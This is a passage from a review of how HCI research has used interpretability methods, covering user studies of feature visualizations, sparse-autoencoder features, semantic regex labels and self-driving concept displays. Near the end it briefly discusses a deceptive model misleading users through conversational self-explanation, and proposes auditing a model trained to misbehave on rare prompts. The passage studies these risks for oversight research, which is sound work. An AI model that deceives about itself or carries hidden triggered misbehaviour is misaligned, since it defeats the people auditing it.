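All three chatbot studies used small open models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, because the researchers needed access to the activations and fast replies. Size also affected the quality of the results. For the 2026 study, Karny and colleagues rejected Llama-3.2-3B, the model they had used in 2025, because its behaviour in conversation was too inconsistent to analyse reliably. A persona vector is also specific to the model it came from, so each new model needs new vectors and new checks.

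Researchers can also work with larger open models. Lincroft and colleagues ran PatchLens on one with 70 billion parameters. But outside researchers can't read ChatGPT's activations because the model is closed, so OpenAI would have to build the gauge itself or give others access. Users would then have to trust OpenAI about what the gauge measured.

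## What controlled tests say about people's understanding

Most of the evaluations so far asked people whether they found a tool useful or trusted it. In a stricter test, researchers hold back a fact about the network, such as which of two photographs activates a unit more, and check whether people who have seen the display can work it out. The longest series of such tests is on the pictures that feature visualization generates.

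### Guessing which photograph activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the 2017 version of the method on InceptionV1. Participants saw generated pictures that strongly activated a channel and others that activated it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. In a comparison condition, they saw photographs from the dataset instead of generated pictures.

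The main experiment had ten participants. They were right 82 per cent of the time with generated pictures, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to 50 per cent with neither, which is the rate for guessing. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people had the same overall result, and people who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

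The generated pictures helped a lot, but photographs helped more, and finding those photographs only requires running the network on a dataset. But the task may have favoured photographs because the test images were photographs too. If a unit's top images all show dogs' heads on grass, a participant can match a new picture by its grass without knowing whether the unit detects heads. Generated pictures were supposed to help people tell which of the two the unit detects, but participants rarely needed to know that for this task.

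### Covering part of the picture

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, covered a different part of each with a square, and asked participants which copy still activated the unit more. If the unit detects heads, someone who knows this should choose the copy where the head is visible.

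Five groups of 50 crowdworkers did this task, four with different kinds of reference images and one with none. The group with generated pictures was right 67 per cent of the time. The groups with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. People with no reference images scored 60 per cent. They could do better than chance because the main object in a photograph is often what matters. Always choosing the copy that hid less of that object would have scored 63 per cent.

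The generated pictures therefore raised people's scores by about seven percentage points over what they could guess without them, and helped no more than plain photographs did. Careless crowdworkers are unlikely to explain this, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. But the task was hard, because for some photographs the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts. People tended to do better when the difference was larger.

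Both experiments used a method from 2017, and there are now better ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the covering task with 174 people, who did significantly better with pictures from a newer method called MACO than with pictures from the older method. The study compared the older pictures, two versions of the newer ones, and no pictures, but did not test the newer pictures against photographs.

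In their study of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues gave people the harder task of describing a generated picture without any hint. They also asked how well a picture matched a given word, but noted that the word gives away what the picture is supposed to show. An interface that prints "floppy ear" under a picture has the same problem, because users may see the ear only after reading the label.

### Newer networks and less extreme images

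*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the original choice task to test 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. Photographs helped participants more than generated pictures did in every network where the researchers compared them. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), even though some were far larger or were trained on 400 times as many images.

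People were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs. The researchers had made the task as easy as possible by using the images that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset. They repeated it for two networks with test images from around the 99th percentile of activation, which is still unusually strong. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with generated pictures. People had apparently learned to recognize a unit's most extreme images, but not to predict how it behaves on others. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' proof that the highest point of a function shows little about the rest of it.

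Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the choice task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. Participants could use the weakly activating photographs to rule out one of the answers. If those all show corn, the test photograph without corn is more likely to be correct.

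Comparing each score with its own baseline changes the ranking of networks. ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80, but the transformer was about 27 points above its baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The finding that people did better with photographs than with generated pictures is more secure, because it also held, by 73 per cent to 65, in a version of Borowski and colleagues' experiment where people saw just one strongly activating image.

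### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. They used features extracted from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they showed participants a generated picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. Participants either clicked on where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people.

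The score for a click depends on how active the feature is at that spot compared with the rest of the photograph. For clicks on spots with above-average activation, the formula is:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the photograph where the feature is less active than at the clicked spot, and m is the same share for a spot with average activation. If m is 0.8 and p is 0.9, the score is 0.75. An average spot always scores 0.5, so a feature that is active over half the photograph has no advantage over one confined to a small area.

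Typical click scores ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2, a widely used model that learned from images without labels, to 0.86 for an ordinary image classifier of similar size. People could often predict where a learned feature would appear. This is encouraging for interfaces built on sparse autoencoders, but everyone saw the same three kinds of evidence, so the experiment can't show which helped. Features active in a small area were easier to understand. The correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91 across models, but only six models were tested.

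DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks but the highest for confidence, 3.68 out of 5. A designer who had only asked people how well they understood the features might have chosen DINOv2 as the best model to build an interface for.

Experiments with people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and autoencoders can have far more features than that. Automatic measures would be cheaper, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard ones for vision autoencoders did not correlate with one another or with a score for how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a written explanation. The researchers checked this score in a user study, but the study began with only 21 participants and covered two features. It is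 therefore too early to replace people with any of these measures.

### Structured labels for language-model features

In the closest equivalent to the choice task for language models, people try to write text that activates a feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this task to test a new kind of label. The team included Arvind Satyanarayan, who had worked on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and Fred Hohman, who had worked on Summit.

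A semantic regex describes a feature in a small formal language instead of ordinary prose. It has three basic parts:

| Part | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |

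Labels can chain these parts together, offer alternatives or make a part optional. They can also restrict matches to a context. For example, a pattern for colours in political text matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". A language model writes these labels, just as it writes prose labels.

Twenty-four AI experts from the researchers' own institution took part in the study, which used 12 features from GPT-2. Given a feature's label, each person wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and a similar fourth phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the first three phrases minus the activation for the fourth. For example, if the first three produced activations of 2, 9 and 5 and the fourth produced 1, the score would be 8. A high score means the person could tell roughly what does and doesn't activate the feature.

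Average scores were at least as high with semantic regexes as with prose labels for 9 of the 12 features. One feature responded to times followed by "p.m.", and its regex was `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Everyone who saw this regex included "p.m." in their phrases, whereas one person who saw the prose label took it to mean any time in the evening and left "p.m." out. But short labels sometimes left out too much. For a feature that responded to days of the week in full sentences, the regex `[:field days of the week:]` led many people to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

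The study doesn't establish that the formal notation caused the improvement, because the prose labels were also much longer. Across the features that Boggust and colleagues measured, the median regex had 41 characters, while the median label from the prose method used in the user study had 139. Another prose method had a median of 55, so a fairer comparison would have included its labels. The researchers also chose features for which both labels were accurate. Many automatic labels are inaccurate, and a precise notation could make a wrong label more convincing. The study also compared labels only with other labels. Given the results for images, an obvious next step is to test whether either kind works better than a plain list of texts that activate the feature.

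### Explanations at work

People rarely need to predict a unit's activation in their jobs, so the next question is whether explanations help them make better decisions. The best-known HCI study of this is *Interpreting Interpretability* (CHI 2020), in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the model's data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at exactly 38.

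Six of the data scientists used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so users can inspect each one. The other five used SHAP. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data had three names for the same category of federal worker. The team then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though more experienced participants did this less. Some trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available.

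Everyone in the group of 11 had one of the tools, so their results can't show whether the charts caused the overconfidence or people would have approved the model anyway. Neither tool displays hidden layers. But the findings are still a warning for designers of feature pages and attribution graphs, which look just as official as a curve of income against age and are harder to read.

Doctors have taken part in more direct comparisons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is a systematic review, mostly of studies on heatmaps and similar displays. It includes a study of 35 neurosurgeons, which it rates as having a low risk of bias. Their diagnoses were 82.5 per cent accurate without help and 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction. Adding saliency maps raised accuracy only to 88.5 per cent, and 31 per cent of the changes they prompted were wrong. In another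 study, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust.

An explanation can help people predict a model's output without helping them use the model better. Kaur and colleagues describe experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict the output of models with fewer inputs, but were no more willing to follow those models' predictions. Showing people too much of a model's workings could also make them more likely to follow it when it was wrong, apparently because the detail overwhelmed them.

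### Concepts inside a self-driving car

The most ambitious recent test put a display of internal concepts in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published in Nature in September 2026, describes a module called CW-Net. The researchers insert it into the middle of the planner, the neural network that decides where the car goes. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that they trained it on 130 million labelled driving scenes to turn the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The rest of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path, and the car displays them as it drives.

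Unlike TalkTuner's gauges, the concepts on CW-Net's screen help determine what the system does. But people have to choose and label the concepts in advance, so the display can't reveal one that nobody thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder might. The concepts are also guaranteed to play this role only in the planner with CW-Net installed. The original planner might have made the same decision for a different reason.

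Tomov, who works at Motional and was one of the senior researchers on the project, gives two examples from the tests in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026). In one, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the team removed the cone. The display indicated that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

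In the other example, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had accounted for the cyclist. The display suggested it had not, and the driver became more cautious. Further analysis confirmed that a backup system had been braking. According to MIT News, the planner's chosen path would have caused a collision.

These cases are persuasive because the researchers could check the explanations without relying on the display, by removing the cone and by finding out which system had braked. The team also ran larger online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved non-experts' predictions of what the car would do. Better prediction should help a safety driver decide when to take over, but measuring that would require recording when drivers intervene and whether they needed to.

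### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Several of these displays look successful on one measure and disappointing on another:

| Display | Favourable result | Less favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures of channels | 82% correct, against about 50% with no images | 92% correct with photographs |
| Features from DINOv2 | Highest confidence of six models | Lowest score for locating features |
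| Medical heatmaps | High ratings for clarity and trust | Diagnoses only 0.8 points more accurate than with AI predictions alone |

The result for generated pictures depends on what they are compared with. A company deciding whether to show users anything at all could reasonably treat the 82 per cent as a success, but a designer choosing what to show should prefer photographs. The other two rows compare people's impressions with their performance. Performance should usually count for more, because confidence and ratings can show that people are willing to use a tool but not that they understand the model.

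More trust isn't always an improvement, as with the Neural Transparency sunburst. In the cyclist case, the explanation was valuable because it made the driver trust the planner less. It would have been rated a failure on a questionnaire where higher trust meant a better score. A better experiment would include cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, and record whether people follow it only when it is right.

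Very little of this evidence concerns features or circuits in language models. Only one of these experiments, the semantic regex study, tested whether people could predict when a language model's features activate. It involved 24 people and 12 features from a model released in 2019. The PatchLens comparison was about hidden states instead, and the ConceptViz study collected ratings rather than testing predictions. Only three of Li and colleagues' participants had experience in AI explainability research.

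None of these experiments had people make predictions from an attribution graph. A future experiment could use the Dallas prompt, showing one group the graph and another group only the prompt and the answer. Both groups would then predict the model's output after the researchers replace the Texas features with California ones. A third group should see just the texts that activate each feature, since plain examples outperformed the more sophisticated display in the experiments with images.

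## How much HCI work uses these methods, and why so little

There seems to be no count of how many HCI papers use feature visualization, sparse autoencoders or activation patching. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, built a graph of 185,384 papers around the two main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), trained a classifier to sort the papers by topic, and traced which ones cited interpretability work. Someone could do the same for the HCI conference CHI, the visualization conference IEEE VIS and the intelligent user interfaces conference IUI. For now, the best evidence comes from four collections of tools and papers that researchers assembled for other reasons.

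### What visualization researchers found in 2018

Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) surveyed interactive visualization for neural networks in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*. Two of the four researchers, Minsuk Kahng and Duen Horng Chau, had worked on ActiVis. They searched visualization and machine-learning venues, workshops, preprints, company blogs and Distill, because much of the field was too new to have appeared in journals. For each work, they asked why people wanted the visualization, who would use it, what part of the network it showed and how, whether people used it during or after training, and where they had applied it.

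Their overview table contains 38 representative works. Nine appeared in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* (TVCG), and only one at CHI. Few of the tools for model builders were widely used. The best-known exception was TensorBoard, which comes with Google's machine-learning software and mostly plots measures such as accuracy during training.

Hohman and colleagues put attribution and feature visualization last in their survey's list of ways to visualize a network, and chose not to discuss them in detail. They explained that papers on these methods came from AI and computer vision, focused mainly on algorithms, and rarely included anything interactive. They thought visual analytics systems could adopt the methods in future. So visualization researchers writing in the same year as Olah's team also saw the methods and the interfaces as largely separate work.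 This isn't fully independent support for the 2018 claim, because they cited the Olah team's article when they called for combining the two. But they knew the visualization literature well and could easily have objected if they disagreed.

The survey also describes two exceptions. Hohman and others presented ShapeShop at CHI, the main HCI conference, in 2017, a year before Olah's team made their claim. It lets a beginner choose some simple shapes, train a small classifier on them, and use feature visualization to see a picture generated to maximize the score for each shape. DGMTracker, a tool for diagnosing problems in training generative models, uses attribution between hidden units to estimate how much other neurons contributed to a failing neuron's output.

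The survey can't show what share of HCI research used interpretability methods. The 38 works are a selection, and the search concentrated on visualization and AI, so it would have missed much HCI research that explains AI without displaying a network.

### Eleven interfaces in a design space

Huang and colleagues built their design space from methods rather than from existing tools. They took techniques from recent surveys of mechanistic interpretability, kept the ones that people had used for more than description, and sorted the possibilities along the four dimensions from the first section:

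| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Inspect, steer, edit |
| Target | Activations, components, circuits, parameters |
| Referent | Concepts, computations, information about the user, behaviour |
| Purpose | Understanding the mechanism, sensemaking, decision support, auditing, control |

Choosing one option from each row gives 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 combinations. Huang and colleagues exclude the 20 that pair steering with parameters, because steering acts on activations. The list is meant to make designers consider combinations that nobody has tried, though some will be untried for good reason.

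They then placed 11 existing interfaces in this space. Eight work on activations, none work on parameters, and seven let the user change something inside the model. Only three, TalkTuner and the two Neural Transparency displays, are for lay users.

The 27 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many interpretability interfaces are for lay users, because Huang and colleagues call the 11 tools examples and give no rule for choosing them. All three lay interfaces share at least one author with Huang and colleagues' paper. The list leaves out Summit and SAEfarer, and also PatchLens, which came out in the same month and would have been a fourth tool for non-experts. It includes GANPaint but doesn't count it as a lay interface, although a user can paint a door onto a church without knowing any machine learning. The small number still suggests that lay interfaces are scarce, because these researchers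 wanted to interest HCI in them and had good reason to look for examples.

### Fifty-one interfaces for image generators

*A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models*, a short 2026 paper, has clearer rules for which systems to include. Each had to introduce a new way of interacting, let people refine an image in steps, and change how the model generates it. The researchers began with 21 systems they already knew, added 33 more using four surveys as a starting point, and removed three that failed these criteria, which left 51. Most date from 2021 to 2025.

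The researchers describe each system by what the user manipulates, what changes inside the model, and the function that connects the two. For a slider, the function might be:

w₁ = w₀ + sΔw

Here s is the position of the slider and Δw is a direction. In GANSlider, a system from CHI 2022, w is a list of numbers that sets the style of the image. The formula is the same as the steering formula in the first section, with different letters. So some HCI researchers had been studying steering for years without necessarily calling it interpretability, and a count based on that word would miss their work.

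Across the 51 systems, people mostly controlled the image through text prompts or visual inputs such as masks. The systems most often exposed two parts of the model: feature maps, which are grids of activations, and low-rank adaptations, which are small trained additions to the weights. A system can expose activations to its own software without showing them to anyone. In Prompt-to-Prompt, the user changes a word in the prompt, and for part of the process the software reuses the attention maps from the original prompt. Activation patching also copies internal values from one run into another, but Prompt-to-Prompt does this to edit a picture, and the user learns little about the model.

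The collection can't show how common inspection tools are, because its researchers excluded tools that only analyse a model. They also report which parts were most common but don't give the counts.

One of their proposals shows what HCI could add to a method. Equal movements of a slider don't produce equal visible changes. Moving it from 0 to 1 might barely alter a face, while moving it from 1 to 2 turns the face into someone else's. The researchers suggest learning a curve that maps the slider's position to a distance along the direction, so that equal movements look about equally large. An interpretability researcher who only wants to know whether a direction has an effect would have little reason to work on this problem.

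The last collection, *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), covers research on making language models safer. The search included HCI and visualization venues as well as machine learning and NLP ones, but the table of nearly 70 works lists only one paper from TVCG and one from IUI. The topic partly explains this, since the collection is limited to made-up facts, harmful output, bias and leaks of private data. Still, the team included Chau, who would have known where to find HCI and visualization papers.

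### How long the methods took to arrive

Another way to measure engagement is to ask how long HCI or visualization researchers took to build on a method after it appeared.

| Method | Appeared | Early HCI or visualization tool | Appeared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | November 2017 | Summit | April 2019 | About a year and a half |
| Sparse autoencoder features | October 2023 | ConceptViz | September 2025 | Almost two years |
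| Activation patching | 2020 | PatchLens | November 2026 | About six years |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | Neural Transparency | 2025 | Under six months |

The gaps depend on which publications and tools are used to date them. The table dates feature visualization from the Distill article that made it popular, but researchers were generating images to excite single neurons by 2009, which would make the gap about ten years. Keeping the Distill date but dating the tool from ShapeShop instead of Summit would make the gap negative. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the first uses of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of them by Vig and co-authors. Vig had built BertViz the year before.

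None of these tools can safely be called "the first". Li and colleagues make this claim for ConceptViz, but Anthropic had published a feature browser in 2023. Lincroft and colleagues claim that PatchLens is the first browser-based tool to offer non-experts both the logit lens and activation patching on large research models. That may well be right, but the claim needs those qualifications because InTraVisTo and Google's Patchscopes page had already offered some of the same functions.

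HCI researchers can move fast. Karny and colleagues built an interface based on persona vectors within months. Once tools for autoencoder features began to appear, others followed quickly. SAE Semantic Explorer appeared in the same year as ConceptViz, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler followed with Concept Explorer in March 2026. The slow pace of academic publishing therefore doesn't explain the longer gaps.

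Several explanations are plausible, but all are inferences from what people built and when. None of the sources reports asking HCI researchers why they rarely used these methods.

### People wanted other things

HCI research usually starts from a task people want to do, and few people want to inspect a hidden layer. Huang and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT in which users asked for information or advice in 49 per cent of messages and asked it to carry out a task in 40 per cent. They also cite research in which lay users mostly preferred signs of a model's confidence and context for its answers. People wanted to know when to trust the model and how to control it more than how it worked.

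This is probably the best explanation for the shortage of interfaces for lay users. But what people ask for isn't always what would help them. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, adding citations to a chatbot's answers raised people's trust even when the citations were random, though trust dropped when people checked them. Giving people the sources they ask for may therefore lead them to trust answers they should doubt.

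Interpretability methods could also provide the confidence signals that users want. A probe could estimate from a hidden state how likely an answer is to be correct. Building a display based on that estimate would take a lot of interpretability work, but the user would see only "70 per cent sure".

The explanation fits engineers and auditors less well, because looking inside a model is often part of their job. Most of the tools in the 2018 survey were for people who build or apply models, and those tools still relied mainly on charts of raw activations and training statistics.

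### The methods kept changing

Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in NLP, most of whom did not work on interpretability. When they asked what interpretability research lacked, about a tenth of the replies mentioned agreement on which methods were reliable. Agreement has not improved much since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes six diverging research orientations, including ambitious, pragmatic and automated interpretability.

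Some of the faults in interpretability methods would show up directly in an interface. Huang and colleagues note that steering vectors work inconsistently on text unlike the examples used to produce them, and can change unrelated behaviour. Designers might reasonably wait for better methods.

But HCI researchers have used other methods despite their unreliability. Lincroft and colleagues point out that research on explanations for users mostly concerns techniques that rate the importance of inputs. Saliency maps, one such technique, often look much the same whether or not the model has learned anything. Users also treat highlighted regions as causes when the model doesn't rely on those regions.

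The speed at which the methods changed may have mattered more than the error rate. LIME and SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so a designer can replace the model and keep the interface. A feature page is tied to one dictionary for one layer of one model. Researchers moved from pictures of neurons to autoencoder features in 2023, and by 2025 they were drawing attribution graphs of transcoder features. The CNNVis team spent twelve months designing their tool with experts. A team that spent as long on a feature browser could have finished after its intended users had moved on to attribution graphs.

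### Code for specialists, and models that few could run

Interpretability methods are mostly available to other researchers as code. Lincroft and colleagues say that two widely used libraries, TransformerLens and NNsight, require familiarity with how language models are implemented in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. In their workshop for philosophy students, answering even a simple question required reading function signatures and chaining Python calls.

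This was a serious obstacle for the students, but less so for HCI researchers who build tools. Computer scientists who could program well built ActiVis and Summit. For them, ready-made data may have been more useful than easier code. Neuronpedia's labels, for instance, saved the ConceptViz team much work.

Interpretability experiments remain difficult even when users don't have to write code. The students in the workshop posed questions and wrote single prompts without much trouble, but they struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. Lincroft and colleagues concluded that this was the real barrier. Even a stray space at the end of a prompt changes which token the model predicts, and two people who tried an early version of PatchLens lost confidence in it after this produced misleading output. The team changed the software to remove such spaces, but a user can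 still spoil an experiment with a prompt that ends at a full stop, where the model will predict punctuation.

Limited access to models is a stronger explanation, at least for recent work. The leading chatbots are closed, and a web browser can only run small open models. Lincroft and colleagues found that existing teaching tools let users work with a large model or choose their own prompts, but not both. PatchLens allows both through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service that runs open models of up to 405 billion parameters. It therefore depends on servers that its makers may not control.

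Access also affects whether people care about the results. Several of the philosophy students doubted that the logit lens applied to their questions, because they had been studying a base model, which only continues text, rather than an assistant like the ones they knew.

None of this can explain the situation in 2018, because Olah's team and the visualization researchers were studying the same kinds of freely available image classifiers, which ran on ordinary research computers.

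### Communities that read different things

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how two groups came to study the same language models but had little contact with each other. NLP researchers had been analysing the insides of neural networks since about 2016. The mechanistic interpretability community grew out of Olah's work on image classifiers and moved to language models in 2021. It attracted people from outside NLP, and sometimes from outside machine learning, many of whom worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

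Until mid-2023, this second group shared most of its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help make AI more powerful. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods, though many NLP researchers didn't know how much work was being shared on the forums.

Saphra and Wiegreffe don't discuss HCI, but it is reasonable to guess that their account applies to it. If two groups with the same models and similar methods could miss each other's work, HCI researchers could easily miss the work of both. The 2026 paper on image generators may be an example. It proposes that people paint directly on the feature maps of a diffusion model, but it doesn't cite Paint with Ember, which works in much the same way. Goodfire had announced Paint with Ember on its own website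 the year before.

Separation can't be the only explanation, however. Hohman and colleagues knew about feature visualization, since they searched blogs and Distill for their survey and included a picture of the Olah team's interface, but they still treated it as a subject for other researchers.

Some individual researchers, including Satyanarayan, have also worked in both fields for years. Catherine Yeh worked on AttentionViz, TalkTuner, and the design space by Huang and colleagues. David Bau worked on GAN Dissection and the Hidden Layers installation, and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A small group of people probably knew both fields well, while most of their colleagues knew only one.

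### Interpretability teams built their own

Olah's team, Anthropic and Neuronpedia all made interfaces because they needed them for their research. Huang and colleagues report that interpretability interfaces, several of which Neuronpedia hosts, have so far mainly benefited auditors and safety researchers. A team that invents a method can start building an interface for it before others know about it, and can change the two together.

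In-house interfaces leave less for HCI researchers to invent. A second feature browser is harder to publish than the first, which may be one reason papers like ConceptViz emphasize being first so heavily. But these interfaces have also made later HCI work possible, as Neuronpedia's data did for ConceptViz, so their overall effect on HCI research could be positive or negative.

In-house work doesn't explain the lack of user testing. Hohman and colleagues noted in 2018 that most AI papers in this area included no user studies. An HCI team could have compared Anthropic's feature pages with plain lists of texts without building a new interface or having access to a closed model.

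### The case for restraint

HCI researchers may have been right to hold back. A product built around feature visualization in 2018 would have shown people generated pictures that, as later experiments found, explain a unit less well than ordinary photographs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by people who work on these methods, reports that interpretability has produced few tools that anyone uses to make leading AI systems safer. It also says that the methods don't yet outperform simpler approaches that treat the model as a black box, so a designer who chose one of those probably gave up little.

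Interactive explanations of language models also have a mixed record. Lincroft and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues compared interactive web articles with static versions. The interactive articles improved people's understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. Scores on language models fell in every group, including one that had read nothing. The language-model article used among the simplest such tools, which let people mask a word and see how the model's predictions changed.

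A convincing interface can also do harm by suggesting that people understand more than they do. The review gives the example of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The firm used this false claim to argue against regulation, and it could have used a polished attribution graph to illustrate its argument.

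These are good reasons to keep the methods out of products, but weaker reasons not to study them. The experiment that compared generated pictures with photographs came out in 2020, three years after the article that popularized the pictures. It required recruiting participants and designing a sensible task, which HCI researchers are good at. If more of them had been involved, they might have found the weakness sooner.

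### Asking the model instead

Some inspection tools may also prove unnecessary. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that people should learn about a model by talking to it. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation over several turns in which the model takes the initiative in helping the user understand it. The model keeps track of what the user knows and where they are confused, and the user gradually forms a better picture of the model.

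They imagine, for example, a chess program that has discovered ideas no human player knows. The program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. A map of the program's features would contain the same ideas, but the player would have to find them and work out what they were for.

Explaining a model through conversation suits lay users, who already know how to hold a conversation and don't need to learn what a layer is. It also fits the way HCI researchers work, because its success depends on what the person ends up understanding.

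Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach relies on a cooperative model, that a deceptive one could mislead the user, and that a conversation may leave out important behaviour. They think methods that inspect the model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also note that the approach is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people with the same question will have different conversations, so it is hard to run a controlled comparison or repeat someone else's result.

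How much inspection a conversation can replace depends largely on how accurate the model's descriptions of itself are. Huang and colleagues imagine a model that screens job applications and writes that a candidate shows limited leadership potential, when the name of the candidate's university led to that assessment. Asking for more detail might only produce more text about leadership. With their proposed tool, Causal Auditor, a reviewer would compare two CVs that differ only in the university, see where the model's internal features differ, and swap those features to test whether the assessment changes.

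But the reviewer could learn much of this without looking inside the model, by changing the university and seeing whether the recommendation changed. Access to internal features would help most when the reviewer didn't already suspect a particular cause. A list of the features that most affected the decision might then include the university, which the reviewer could test the same way.

A conversational approach may create new work for inspection tools. It depends on the model's representation of the user, which TalkTuner showed can be wrong and can change the advice people get. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing the TalkTuner study, and suggest combining conversation with inspection. Researchers would alter a model's internals while asking it to explain the effects, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A lying model would then have to keep its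 explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. This would require an interface that lets a person follow both the conversation and the intervention, and PatchLens suggests that the intervention alone is hard to follow.

### What interpretability researchers want from HCI

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a very long review, argues for more HCI work in two paragraphs. It identifies three groups who could use interfaces to a model's internals. Engineers could see and adjust representations as they build a system. Auditors could look for rare but serious errors that ordinary testing can miss. End users could judge better when to trust a model, and could have controls to manipulate directly as well as a text box. For these controls, the review cites Carter and Nielsen's 2017 essay, the source of the font sliders.

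Others have made similar requests. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, 66 per cent of respondents named explainability for users as a reason interpretability matters, but respondents also said the field needed more user studies and human-centred work. "Center humans" is one of the paper's four recommendations. Lee and colleagues list user-centred presentation among the open problems in using interpretation for safety. In 2018, Hohman and colleagues had already asked for more HCI specialists, because tools with many linked panels could overwhelm users.

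People in both fields have been asking for much the same thing for years, but their requests lack detail. "Human-centred", for example, could mean a clearer colour scheme or an experiment with 500 people. This vagueness may be part of the reason so little has come of the requests.

The proposal about auditors is the easiest to turn into research. Auditors have a defined task and a reason to look inside the model, and researchers can score their work. Researchers could train an open model to misbehave on rare prompts, give auditors an interface to its internals, and see how many find the fault. A second group should have the same amount of time but only a chat window. According to the review, interpretability researchers have too often left out this kind of comparison.

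The proposal about end users is harder to act on, because most people use closed commercial chatbots. A company would have to choose to show its customers what its model had inferred about them, and it might not want to raise the same privacy concerns as TalkTuner. Huang and colleagues add that a company could use the same inferences to target advertising.
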